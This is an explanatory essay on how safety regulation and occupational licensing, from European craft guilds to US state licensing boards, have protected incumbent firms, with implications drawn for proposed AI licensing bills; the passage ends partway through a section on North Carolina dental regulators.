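# Safety Regulation That Protected Incumbent Industries, and What It Implies for AI Licensing

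## How safety rules can benefit existing firms

Governments limit who may practice medicine, fly passengers, take deposits or sell a new drug, usually citing safety or financial stability. Some of these limits have also shielded incumbents (firms or workers already established in a market) from entrants (those trying to start selling in it), and a rule can do this whether or not it makes anyone safer. Economists, lawyers and historians have argued for decades about how often this happens, by what means, and whether a government can make people safer without protecting incumbents.

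The argument is now relevant to artificial intelligence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills in the US Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, that would each let the federal government block dangerous AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working on a similar power in September. These proposals mainly target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Critics reply that such rules would entrench the largest developers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that a large developer under pressure from rivals may back onerous rules because smaller firms will struggle to meet them, and that firms in other industries have done the same. There is also historical evidence in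 favor of regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, credit it with safer food, more secure bank accounts, and cleaner air and water.

### What each kind of rule stops an entrant from doing

People often use "licensing" loosely for several different tools, which bar entrants to very different degrees.

| Tool | What an entrant must do before selling | What an entrant may do without it |
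| --- | --- | --- |
| License | Obtain the government's permission to sell the service or product | Nothing; selling is an offense |
| Prior approval | Persuade a regulator to agree to the particular product | Sell other products that have approval |
| Registration | File its name and other required details | Nothing until it files, but the authority has no general power to refuse |
| Certification | Nothing | Sell, without claiming to meet the certified standard |
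| Liability | Nothing | Sell, and pay damages if harm follows |

These categories overlap in practice. A certificate that every hospital or insurer requires works almost like a license, and registration becomes a license once the authority may reject applicants. Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the seller, who also bears the cost of waiting. Liability does not block firms from entering the market, but an entrant that cannot buy insurance may stay out anyway, and a firm with few assets may not much fear damages it could never pay.

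### The case for restricting sellers

The standard economic case for safety rules begins with buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain the problem in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). Suppose that car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to be sold, since each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and a buyer will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or three-quarters of p. The market therefore collapses, because buyers will not pay any price that owners ask. Akerlof listed licensing among the remedies, alongside guarantees and brand names. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous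 Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) examined whether a regulator who requires experimental evidence before admitting products to the market also changes consumers' initial confidence in them.

Buyers' lack of information is a better argument for certification than for licensing. A buyer who knows that a seller lacks a certificate can still accept the risk in return for a lower price, but a licensing requirement removes that choice. The argument for barring unlicensed sellers is stronger where the harm falls on people outside the sale, such as residents under a flight path, or depositors at sound banks when another bank's failure sets off a run.

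*George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) describes how, for much of the twentieth century, most economists broadly followed the British economist Cecil Pigou in seeing regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrects market failures. The Chicago economist George Stigler came to doubt this view after he and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulating electric utilities had lowered prices for consumers.

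### How protection arises

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), listed four things an industry would want from the state: cash, control over entry, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out preserves the whole gain for existing firms. Economists call such a gain a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, officially a defense measure. He estimated that it cost consumers at least $5 billion a year and that $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. He argued that occupational licenses also restrict entry, because practicing without one is a crime. His general thesis was that industries "as a rule" acquire the regulation they live under and that it operates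 mainly for their benefit.

Voters outnumber producers, so the theory has to explain why voters tolerate such rules. Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which deals with the difficulty of getting large groups to act together. A rule might cost 60 million buyers $2 each a year and bring ten firms $10 million each. The buyers would lose $120 million and the firms would gain $100 million, so the country would be poorer. But no buyer would spend an afternoon fighting a $2 loss, and each could leave the campaigning to others. Each of the ten firms could afford a lobbyist, and the others would notice if one didn't pay its share.

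Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Across 48 states, the limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less), and where more of the highways had a high-quality surface. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, though for six-wheel trucks the estimate for road surface was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more openly, allowing a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station but 7,000 if it served two or more. The road-surface result is consistent with protecting the highways and the rail-haul result with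 protecting the railroads, so the limits may well have done both.

Stigler's second test produced weaker evidence. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. He estimated 22 effects across eleven occupations, and nine were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He conceded that the results were "not robust". They are thin support for a claim about what happens as a rule, and an appraisal in ProMarket, the online publication of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had already called the economists' version of the theory the most promising available while pointing to significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence.

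Stigler did not think that politics always favors the biggest firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. A rule can protect all incumbents against newcomers, or help small incumbents at the expense of large ones.

Some regulation fitted the theory badly. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of rules that made electric utilities charge the same rate to a customer next door to the grid and to one 500 miles away, which is hard to explain as a favor to producers. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, offered a more general account in 1976. His regulator wants political support, M, which rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as the price to consumers, p, goes up. Support is greatest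 at the price where

(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

that is, where the support gained from producers by a slightly higher price just equals the support lost among consumers. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so dπ/dp is zero and a small cut in price costs the industry almost nothing while it pleases buyers. A vote-seeking regulator therefore stops short of the monopoly price. The same logic lets a regulator overcharge one group of customers to please another, as with the uniform electricity rates.

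*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how firms can benefit from rules that others support on moral grounds. Yandle had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalls meeting industry representatives who did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that the council would succeed in removing them. The article's title comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competitors. The two groups need not meet or even approve of each other. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers have money at stake. Yandle also explained some expensive rules by noting that uniform requirements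 are easier for an agency to enforce and give it fewer chances to make a mistake.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) that a firm, like the bootlegger, can profit from a measure that hurts its rivals, even if the measure also raises its own costs, as long as it hurts the rivals more. Suppose that a new standard adds $1 to an incumbent's cost per unit and $3 to the cost of the smaller firms whose costs set the market price. If the price rises by $3, the incumbent earns $2 more on every unit it sells, and it comes out ahead unless it loses too many sales. Unlike in a price war, the incumbent does not have to lose money first. Fixed costs tend to have this effect even when nobody intends it, because a small firm spreads them over fewer units. In their introduction to the essays on Stigler's article, Lancieri and Zingales give Hewlett-Packard's push for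 stricter environmental controls as a modern example.

### What would prove capture

Scholars usually call the process that Stigler described "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Carpenter and Moss define capture as the consistent turning of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. They argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

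Few accusations of capture meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss cite as an example an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come around to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, not what the commission did. Carpenter and Moss think the regulation of entry into air travel comes closest to a proven American case, but even there they call proof of the industry's role elusive.

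The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency departs from its instructions, but not when the industry shaped the statute itself, and legislatures set most of the truck weight limits and occupational licensing rules in Stigler's article.

An industry's support for a safety rule is weak evidence about whether the rule protects existing firms from competition. A firm may want buyers to trust its market, for the reason Akerlof gave, or may hope that a mild rule now will prevent a harsh one later. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal standard on cotton dust once they complied with it, and inferred that they valued the barrier it created for new firms. Carpenter and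 Moss answer that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or public support could explain the rule's survival equally well. Opposition is weak evidence too. In a retrospective essay published by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman observes that industries mostly resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labor laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, and then took a prominent part in how the new agencies worked.

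Incumbents can even gain where nobody has captured anything. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modeled a drug regulator facing firms with no political influence at all. The regulator watches test results accumulate on each drug. The harm observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the size of the noise and z(t) is a random term. Reversing an approval is costly, so the regulator holds off until the benefit of approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more. It has less left to learn about a firm that has submitted many drugs before, so that firm can expect quicker decisions, even with a safety reputation below the industry's average. The first drugs for a disease also get through faster than later and better ones. Larger firms gain again from the waiting itself, since a delay that they can absorb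 may cripple a start-up. Zucker, in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, a later paper written with Carpenter and others, shows that capture could produce the same head start for early drugs, so the head start alone cannot reveal its cause.

Protection is therefore distinct from capture. Protection is an effect on the market, and capture is one possible cause of it. A rule that keeps a new firm out harms that firm whether or not anyone intended it to.

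A rule can protect incumbents and still save lives. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that the requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective may benefit health on balance, even though large companies bear its costs far more easily than small innovators do. Carpenter and Moss allow for such cases by distinguishing weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency.

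### Measuring protection

Researchers can test whether a safety rule protected existing firms by comparing entry, prices, quality and safety under the rule with those in a place or period without it. No single measure is enough. A fall in the number of new firms may mean that the rule kept out good competitors or dangerous ones, and a higher price may reflect a better product. The strongest evidence of protection is less entry and higher prices with no measurable gain in quality or safety. Where safety did improve, judging the rule requires weighing the size of that gain against the size of any loss from reduced entry and higher prices.

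Stigler cites a study by Robert Gerwig of natural gas, which the Federal Power Commission reviewed when sellers moved it across state lines. Gerwig found that this gas cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, and attributed the difference to the administrative costs of the reviews, including delay. He needed the gas sold within states as a comparison to separate those costs from everything else that affects gas prices. The study also shows that a rule can raise prices through paperwork and delay even if no one has shut out a rival. Comparisons between states can mislead, however, because the states that adopt a rule may already have differed from the others. For instance, if cities attract both licensing boards and high incomes, licensed workers will earn more even where the license adds nothing to their pay.

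The choice of cases can mislead as badly as the choice of comparison. Moss and Carpenter open their book's *Conclusion* by quoting Posner's 1974 complaint that research on capture "has not been systematic", and they regard the weakness of the evidence as an open secret in the field. Researchers tend to study an industry because something already looks wrong there, such as high prices or a scandal. If ten of 100 safety rules protected incumbents, and scholars wrote up eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, their readers would see protection in two-thirds of the cases, when the true rate is one in ten. The real number of rules is far larger. Lancieri and colleagues count 117 US federal agencies in 2019, and the famous examples come from a handful of them.

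Studying each case more closely does not solve this problem. Every regulation moves income from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll warned, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the contributors found that industry influence was far from complete, but the agencies they studied are not a random sample either.

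## Trades that chose their own entrants: guilds and licensing boards

Under both craft guilds and occupational licensing, people who already practiced a trade had a large say over who else could join it. Many places adopted these systems at different times, so studying them is one way to avoid judging safety rules by a few notorious cases. Historians have gathered records of more than 100,000 guild masters in 27 European towns, and economists have dated the licensing laws of 48 American states for over 250 occupations.

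### How a craft guild controlled entry

A craft guild was an association of artisans in one trade, with exclusive rights from a town or ruler. For several centuries from about 1200, anyone who wanted to practice a trade in most European towns needed a license from that trade's guild, as Ogilvie (2014) recounts in *The Economics of Guilds*. A weavers' guild might hold the sole right in its district to weave and sell certain fabrics, buy the yarn, and hire the spinners. It could therefore lower what its members paid and raise what they charged.

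Entrants to a guild trade usually began with an apprenticeship, several years of unpaid or low-paid work under a master. Many guilds then required them to work for masters by the day as journeymen, usually at capped wages and often moving from town to town. They might also have to pass an examination or submit a "masterpiece" for the masters to judge. Only a master could practice the trade independently.

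Admission to a guild could be very expensive. In the sixteenth century the Paris grocers' guild charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Two centuries later the Paris furriers charged at least as much even to masters' sons, who paid the lowest rate. Some guilds also limited the number of workshops. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the metal engravers' guild allowed at most 20 masters and the clockmakers' guild at most 72. Very few guilds admitted women, apart from masters' widows, who had lesser rights. Most guilds turned away Jews, former serfs and people born outside marriage, and many required town citizenship, which fewer than half the inhabitants of a typical town held.

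Courts enforced these privileges against members, outsiders and customers. In 1669 a German town court fined a weaver a maidservant's yearly wage for employing a female servant at the loom. In 1742 another court jailed a villager's wife for dealing in nails from elsewhere, after the local nailsmith complained. In 1662 a Bohemian court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

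Guilds and their supporters justified these restrictions mainly as a way to ensure quality. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the French minister who ordered every craft to form a guild, wanted to "close the door to the ignorant". Guilds set rules for raw materials, methods and finished goods, and some put a seal on cloth that passed inspection. The argument had some force, because buyers of cloth or gold often could not judge what they were getting. Johann Joachim Becher, a seventeenth-century adviser to the Austrian emperor, was more candid, writing that the authorities had invented guilds because competition weakened the community's livelihood. Rulers also benefited from guilds, which gave them loans, gifts and help in collecting taxes. Between 1598 and 1760, one German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings every year on lobbying and conflicts with outsiders.

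### Whether guilds secured training or rents

Epstein (1998) argued in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds arose to solve a training problem. A new apprentice wastes materials and takes up the master's time, so the master loses money at first and recovers it later by paying the trained apprentice less than the going wage. Suppose an apprentice costs a master 10 florins a year for three years and then earns him 10 florins a year for four. The master gains 10 florins if the apprentice stays to the end. But after the third year, a rival who has spent nothing on training can offer the apprentice better pay, and if the apprentice leaves, the first master loses 30 florins. Masters who expect this will train fewer apprentices.

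According to Epstein, compulsory guild membership kept masters from poaching each other's apprentices, because a guild could penalize or boycott those who did. On his account, apprenticeships often lasted longer than the craft seemed to need because the extra years repaid the master for the training. Guilds also protected apprentices from masters who would use them as cheap labor and dismiss them before teaching them the craft, and found a new master for an apprentice whose own had died. Epstein saw the entry fee as a kind of bond that deterred unknown masters from exploiting the guild for a quick profit. He accepted that guilds took rents when they could, but denied that they existed for that purpose.

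Epstein also thought historians had overestimated what guilds could enforce. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 percent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. He questioned some famous stories of guilds blocking new technology, too. Makers of fine cloth in the late thirteenth century refused to use the fulling mill, a machine that pounds woolen cloth to thicken it, because early versions damaged good fabric. They stopped objecting once the machine improved.

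Ogilvie presents evidence that many guilds did not provide the training that Epstein credited them with. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters among the Paris goldsmiths had served a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' sons who had not served one, and a quarter had obtained special "privileges", which guilds commonly sold. Among the ribbon-makers of Rouen, fewer than one new master in ten had served a guild apprenticeship. Crafts such as linen weaving, lace making and scythe making had guilds in much of Germany, Austria and Italy, but not in many parts of England, the Low Countries and Switzerland. Many apprentices elsewhere signed private agreements with their masters, enforceable like any other contract. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, agreed with Epstein that apprentices and masters could take advantage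 of each other, but found little evidence that guilds did much to stop them.

Guilds also had a poor record on quality. Their inspectors checked fellow members' work, and guilds punished bad work too lightly to deter it. One German inspector complained in 1660 that anyone who criticized the sealing of cloth made enemies. Wholesale merchants did their own inspections. When a guild did enforce its standards, the motive could be price. In 1661 a German guild refused to seal the cloth of one member, Jacob Zeyher, because he "makes absolutely terrible cloths, but sells them very cheap". Zeyher answered that his customers in Offenburg wanted that kind of cloth. If the seal had only certified quality, they could have kept buying his cheap cloth without it, but the guild used the seal as a license.

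Much of Ogilvie's most detailed evidence came from weavers in Württemberg, in southwestern Germany. Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy*, objected that she had wrongly treated them as typical. Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that she had documented failed guild controls in four major worsted (smooth woolen cloth) industries across Europe, and successful quality control without guilds in eight other cases. She also rejected the argument that guilds must have been useful because they lasted so long. An institution that shrinks the economy can survive for centuries if the people it enriches are powerful enough to keep it.

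In *Access to the Trade*, Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020) tested one part of this dispute on a much larger scale by examining how many new masters were masters' children and how many were born in the town. They reasoned that a guild with valuable rents would keep them for its members' families and neighbors. In Wildberg, a Württemberg town that Ogilvie had studied, over 90 percent of weavers had followed their fathers into the trade. The share was far lower almost everywhere else. Masters' children rarely made up more than 20 percent of new masters in England, and they averaged 26 percent in France, 27 percent in the Low Countries and 36 percent in Germany outside Wildberg. In 61 percent of guilds, locals made up less than half of the new masters. These figures are hard to reconcile with Ogilvie's claim that migrants were among the groups most guilds excluded.

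The records do not show that guild members earned no rents. A guild that admits only 20 masters raises prices regardless of where those masters were born, and a fee of nine years' wages gives existing members a share of whatever a newcomer can expect to earn. The records also cover only the people whom guilds let in, not those they refused or who never applied, and almost all guilds excluded women. A large share of masters' sons would not prove that a guild was closed, either, since more than 60 percent of textile workers in industrial Lancashire followed their fathers into the trade with no guild to favor them. In a review of Ogilvie's 2019 book, *The European Guilds*, Schalk (2020) makes the same objection to her figures on masters' sons. Schalk, who also worked on the study with Prak, nevertheless thinks that few historians today would deny that guilds sought rents to some degree, and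 that the open question is how this varied between periods, crafts and places.

### What happened where guilds were weak or abolished

The butchers' guild of 's-Hertogenbosch, in the Dutch Republic, was one of the exceptions that Prak and colleagues found. In the late eighteenth century all its members were sons or sons-in-law of members, and it admitted some of them as toddlers. In 1770 the commander of the local garrison complained that butchers were overcharging his soldiers, and the town let in outside sellers. Several new butchers settled in the town, eight of them Jewish. Three years later the guild protested that the newcomers could charge less only because their meat was poor. The guild got its privileges back, but on condition that its members restrain their prices, so the authorities evidently did not think that quality alone explained the guild's higher prices.

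Ogilvie gives many examples of trades that grew after guilds lost their powers. The woolen industry of Brno began to grow rapidly in the 1760s, when its weavers' guilds could no longer regulate entry and technology. When some Dutch towns made guilds lower their entry barriers in the 1750s, many poorer people, especially women, joined the trades. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to practice formerly restricted occupations. Conversely, Württemberg's worsted industry contracted after its rulers gave a company of merchant-dyers a monopoly over finishing and exporting the cloth in 1650.

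Yorkshire's West Riding, which had never had strong guilds, built the most successful worsted industry in eighteenth-century Europe on "cheap and nasty" cloth. Merchants and customers inspected the cloth for themselves. Guild-free trades also made fine goods, and Ogilvie cites the lace of Venice, where the makers were all women. In Normandy, 85 percent of cotton manufacturing had moved to small enclaves outside guild control by 1782.

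These comparisons suggest that guilds were unnecessary for quality, but they are weaker evidence of how much guilds harmed the economy. A town may have abolished its guilds because its merchants were already thriving and wanted more freedom, so growth may have led to abolition as well as resulted from it. The German territories where French armies imposed abolition provide better evidence, because they had not chosen it. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found in "The Consequences of Radical Reform" (2011) that the territories where the French made the most extensive reforms later urbanized faster, particularly after 1850. But the French also brought a new civil code and ended feudal dues, so the abolition of guilds can explain only part of the difference. Most of the evidence on guilds also concerns cloth and other ordinary goods, so it is of little use for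 judging trades in which bad work could kill someone.

### How licensing spread in the United States

The young United States had little that resembled a guild system. Wright (2025), in *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, surveyed 15,000 statutes and found that governments licensed only doctors, lawyers and ship pilots for quality, and those unevenly. Most other "licenses" were taxes. Even the medical licenses that private societies issued had little force, since an unlicensed physician could practice legally but could not sue patients for unpaid fees.

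The Supreme Court approved a much stricter kind of license in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). West Virginia had made it a crime to practice medicine without a certificate from the state board of health. To get one, a physician needed a degree from a reputable medical college, a passing result on the board's examination, or ten years of practice in the state, an early case of grandfathering. Frank Dent had practiced for about six years and held a degree from a college of "eclectic" medicine, which favored plant remedies. The board judged the college not reputable, and a court fined Dent $50 for continuing to practice. The justices unanimously upheld his conviction. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that a state may set qualifications to protect the public if they suit the profession and people can meet them through reasonable study. The historian James Mohr, in *Licensed to Practice* (2013),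 traces the law to a medical society whose members competed with practitioners like Dent.

Other trades obtained licensing boards in the following decades, and members of each trade usually held most of the seats on its board. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, reported in "Foxes at the Henhouse" (2017) that statutes required about 85 percent of state licensing boards to have a majority of license holders.

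Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) coded state and federal laws from 1870 to 2020 for *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, the fullest record of this growth. They estimate that licensed occupations employed about 6 percent of American workers in 1950 and employ more than 20 percent today. The share would have doubled to about 12 percent even without new licensing laws after 1950, because occupations that already required a license, such as nursing, grew. New laws account for roughly the other half of today's coverage. Enactments peaked in the early 1970s and have since fallen sharply.

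States rarely reversed these decisions. Legislatures and courts permanently ended fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the data, and many of those covered trades that had nearly disappeared, such as horseshoeing and watchmaking. States eventually replaced more than half of their milder certification and registration laws with licensing.

### Why states adopted licensing

Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim, in "Specialization and Regulation" (2005), attributed early licensing laws mainly to buyers' lack of information. People in growing cities were more likely than villagers to hire someone whose reputation they didn't know, and advances in medicine and other fields made the work harder to judge. Law and Kim found that more urban states tended to adopt licensing earlier. They saw little sign that the laws reduced entry into most of the occupations they examined, which also counts against the view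 that professions sought the laws to keep out competitors.

Stigler had also expected urban states to license earlier, but his reason was that practitioners who live close together can organize more easily. Carollo and colleagues add a third possible reason. A state can recover the fixed cost of setting up a board through license fees only if the occupation is large enough, and large occupations are more common in urban states. A link between cities and early licensing is therefore not enough to choose between the information account and the professional-interest account.

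Carollo and colleagues then tested each account more directly. To measure risk, they scored occupations on the consequences of error and on how much discretion workers had. Surgeons scored 2.35 standard deviations above average, plumbers close to average, and barbers somewhat below. Since people in licensed jobs might describe their work as riskier than it is, they also predicted these scores from written descriptions of each job's tasks, including descriptions from 1939. States were more likely to license riskier and more complex occupations, and tended to license them earlier, as the information account predicts. Over time, though, licensing spread to work where the case for protecting consumers was weaker.

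The researchers also found evidence that professions had sought protection. They looked at nine large occupations, including physicians, dentists, lawyers and real estate brokers, whose state professional associations started in different years. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points. The founding of a national association had no such effect. Some practitioners may have formed an association because a licensing campaign was already under way, so the increase does not prove that associations alone caused the laws.

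Immigration offers a test that is less open to this objection. Carollo and colleagues used earlier settlement patterns, and the trades in which each nationality typically worked, to predict how many immigrants would enter an occupation in each state. These predictions do not depend on whether local practitioners were already organizing. Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants were more likely to become regulated. After an occupation was regulated, predicted immigration led to less actual growth in its number of immigrant workers, which suggests that regulation shielded native-born workers from competition. Risk to the public and protection of incumbents both influenced which occupations states licensed.

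### Why a profession may set its standard too high

Hayne Leland's "Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing" (1979) showed how a minimum standard can rescue a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. Akerlof's numbers for used cars can illustrate the argument. Suppose practitioners' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each could earn an amount equal to their skill in other work, and buyers value the service at one and a half times the skill. Without a standard, this market collapses as Akerlof's car market did.

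Now let the law exclude everyone with skill below s. If everyone else practices, their average skill is (s + 2)/2, and competing buyers will pay

1.5 × (s + 2)/2 = 0.75(s + 2)

The best practitioners stay only if this price is at least 2, which requires s to be at least 2/3. A standard of exactly 2/3 is therefore ideal. Two-thirds of the practitioners then work, and each is worth more to buyers than in any other job, so a higher standard would only exclude useful people.

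But the price keeps rising with the standard. At s = 1.5 buyers pay 2.625 instead of 2, because the average practitioner is better. A profession whose members all have skill above 1.5 would prefer that standard, even though it cuts the total gain from the market roughly in half. In Leland's fuller model, reducing the number of practitioners also raises the price of their services, which benefits the profession at buyers' expense. He showed that a profession that sets its own standard could in principle set it too low, but he thought it was more likely to set it too high. In his analysis, standards do the most good where buyers care a great deal about quality, quality costs little to improve, and poor service has little value.

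Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the cost of training. Let b be the extra amount that consumers would pay because of a further training requirement, c its cost to the average worker and m its cost to members of the professional association, all in proportional terms. Leaving license fees aside, the wage rises by approximately

(εb + σc)/(ε + σ)

where ε reflects how readily consumers switch to other services and σ how readily workers switch occupations. Society should stop adding requirements when b equals c. At that point the wage still rises by c, so association members gain from going further whenever m is smaller than c. It usually is, partly because people already in the occupation can often keep practicing without the new training. A standard can thus be worth having and still be stricter than it should be.

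### What licensing did to wages, prices and safety

In "A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared the same occupations in states that licensed them to different degrees, controlling for general differences between states and between occupations. They estimated that licensing an occupation raised its wages by about 15 percent and its hours per worker by about 3 percent, and reduced its employment by about 29 percent.

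Higher pay may reflect better work, so Kleiner and Soltas used changes in wages and employment to infer what licensing was worth to workers and consumers. Consumers valued licensed services more, but the added value was only about 80 percent of the price increase, so a customer who paid $10 more got about $8 of extra value. Workers recovered about 60 percent of the cost of the required training through higher wages. Licensing reduced the occupation's total surplus for workers and consumers by about 12 percent, and workers bore about 70 percent of that loss. People who had to pay for the training or gave up on the occupation were among those who lost, while incumbents who had qualified under easier rules could keep the higher wage.

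These estimates come from occupations that some states license and others do not. Every state licenses surgeons, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if anyone could perform surgery. It is most informative about borderline occupations, where licensing is likely to benefit the public least.

In "Consumer Protection in an Online World" (2024), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin, Bradley Larsen and Erik Brynjolfsson studied a large website where homeowners request bids for jobs such as plumbing and painting. The site took time to verify each license, so the same professional could appear first without a verified license and later with one. Verification made little difference to whether customers hired someone, while prices and review ratings mattered a good deal. Jobs under stricter state licensing rules attracted less competition and cost more, but customers were no more satisfied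 and no more likely to use the site again.

One would expect that pattern if the stricter rules mainly protected incumbents. However, customers cannot see faults such as dangerous wiring behind a kitchen wall, so reviews written soon after the job will miss them. Online reviews have given buyers information they lacked when many of these laws passed, so a license may have been more useful in 1920 than it is now.

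The evidence on midwives, by contrast, suggests that licensing saved lives. Around 1900, midwives attended about half of American births, and infections after childbirth killed many mothers. States and cities began to license midwives at different times over the next four decades. In "Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health" (2020), D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees used those differences in timing and found that requiring a license reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. In the 1920s about 700 American mothers died for every 100,000 births, so a 7 percent reduction would have prevented about 50 of those deaths.

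Midwifery also fits Leland's conditions. A mother could not easily tell whether a midwife knew how to prevent infection, keeping hands and instruments clean cost little, and a mistake could be fatal. The law may still have driven some midwives out of work and raised the price of a birth. A 7 percent fall in maternal deaths would justify a considerable increase in price, but an increase caused by licensing house painters would be much harder to justify.

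### How boards use their powers

A board also decides whom to discipline and which new services to allow. Allensworth attended dozens of board meetings in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025) and described them in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). Members of the auctioneers' board told her that licensing existed to stop fraud, such as fake bids and misleading descriptions. Members of the alarm installers' board said theirs existed to stop dishonest salespeople from frightening elderly couples into buying systems they did not need. Yet when customers complained of such conduct, the boards tended to dismiss it as a business dispute. They were much harsher on people who worked without a license. Allensworth read a year of disciplinary decisions from a group of boards and found that some boards were ten times as likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work as on one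 about harm to a consumer. License holders had usually made the complaints about unlicensed work.

Part of this large gap may reflect how easy each type of case is to prove. A board can check in minutes whether someone has a license, but a complaint about a misleading sale may rest on two people's conflicting accounts.

Allensworth also described how requirements grew. In the 1990s, drug and alcohol abuse counselors needed about 1,500 hours of supervised practice. Their board later raised this to 3,000, and it had reached 6,000 by the time she attended the board's meetings. People who moved to Tennessee might have to qualify again unless the state recognized their old license. The veterinary board stopped some veterinary technicians from offering home visits to pets whose owners were away, because no veterinarian would be on site. The technicians had planned to give the same medicines and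 injected fluids that owners already gave on their own.

Board members talked about the standing of their profession rather than money, and Allensworth thinks most of them believed what they said. Concern for colleagues also made them lenient. The medical board gave second, third and fourth chances to doctors who had committed serious misconduct, including trading drugs for sex. Members argued that removing a doctor would waste costly training and leave patients without care, but they gave little weight to access to care when deciding whether to admit new practitioners. Stigler's theory does not fully explain this leniency, because a profession that cared only about limiting competition would have been glad to expel its worst members.

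Allensworth compared two kinds of regulator in Tennessee's funeral trade. Funeral directors and cemetery operators both handle bodies and take payment for services years in advance, but a board made up mostly of funeral directors regulated the first group, while state officials regulated the second. She judged the officials' rules simpler and more reasonable, and thought the funeral directors had resisted cheaper alternatives to the traditional service. The Hoover Institution interview also covers doctors in the United Kingdom, where at least half of their regulators are non-doctors who are paid and trained for the role. Allensworth describes the American boards as "born captured" because the industry already staffs its regulator and does not need to win it over. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, proving capture would still require evidence about a particular board's decisions.

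### The North Carolina dentists

The Supreme Court eventually reviewed decisions by the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by about 2003 people without dental licenses were offering the service at lower prices in salons and shopping malls. Most of the dentists who complained to the board objected to the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

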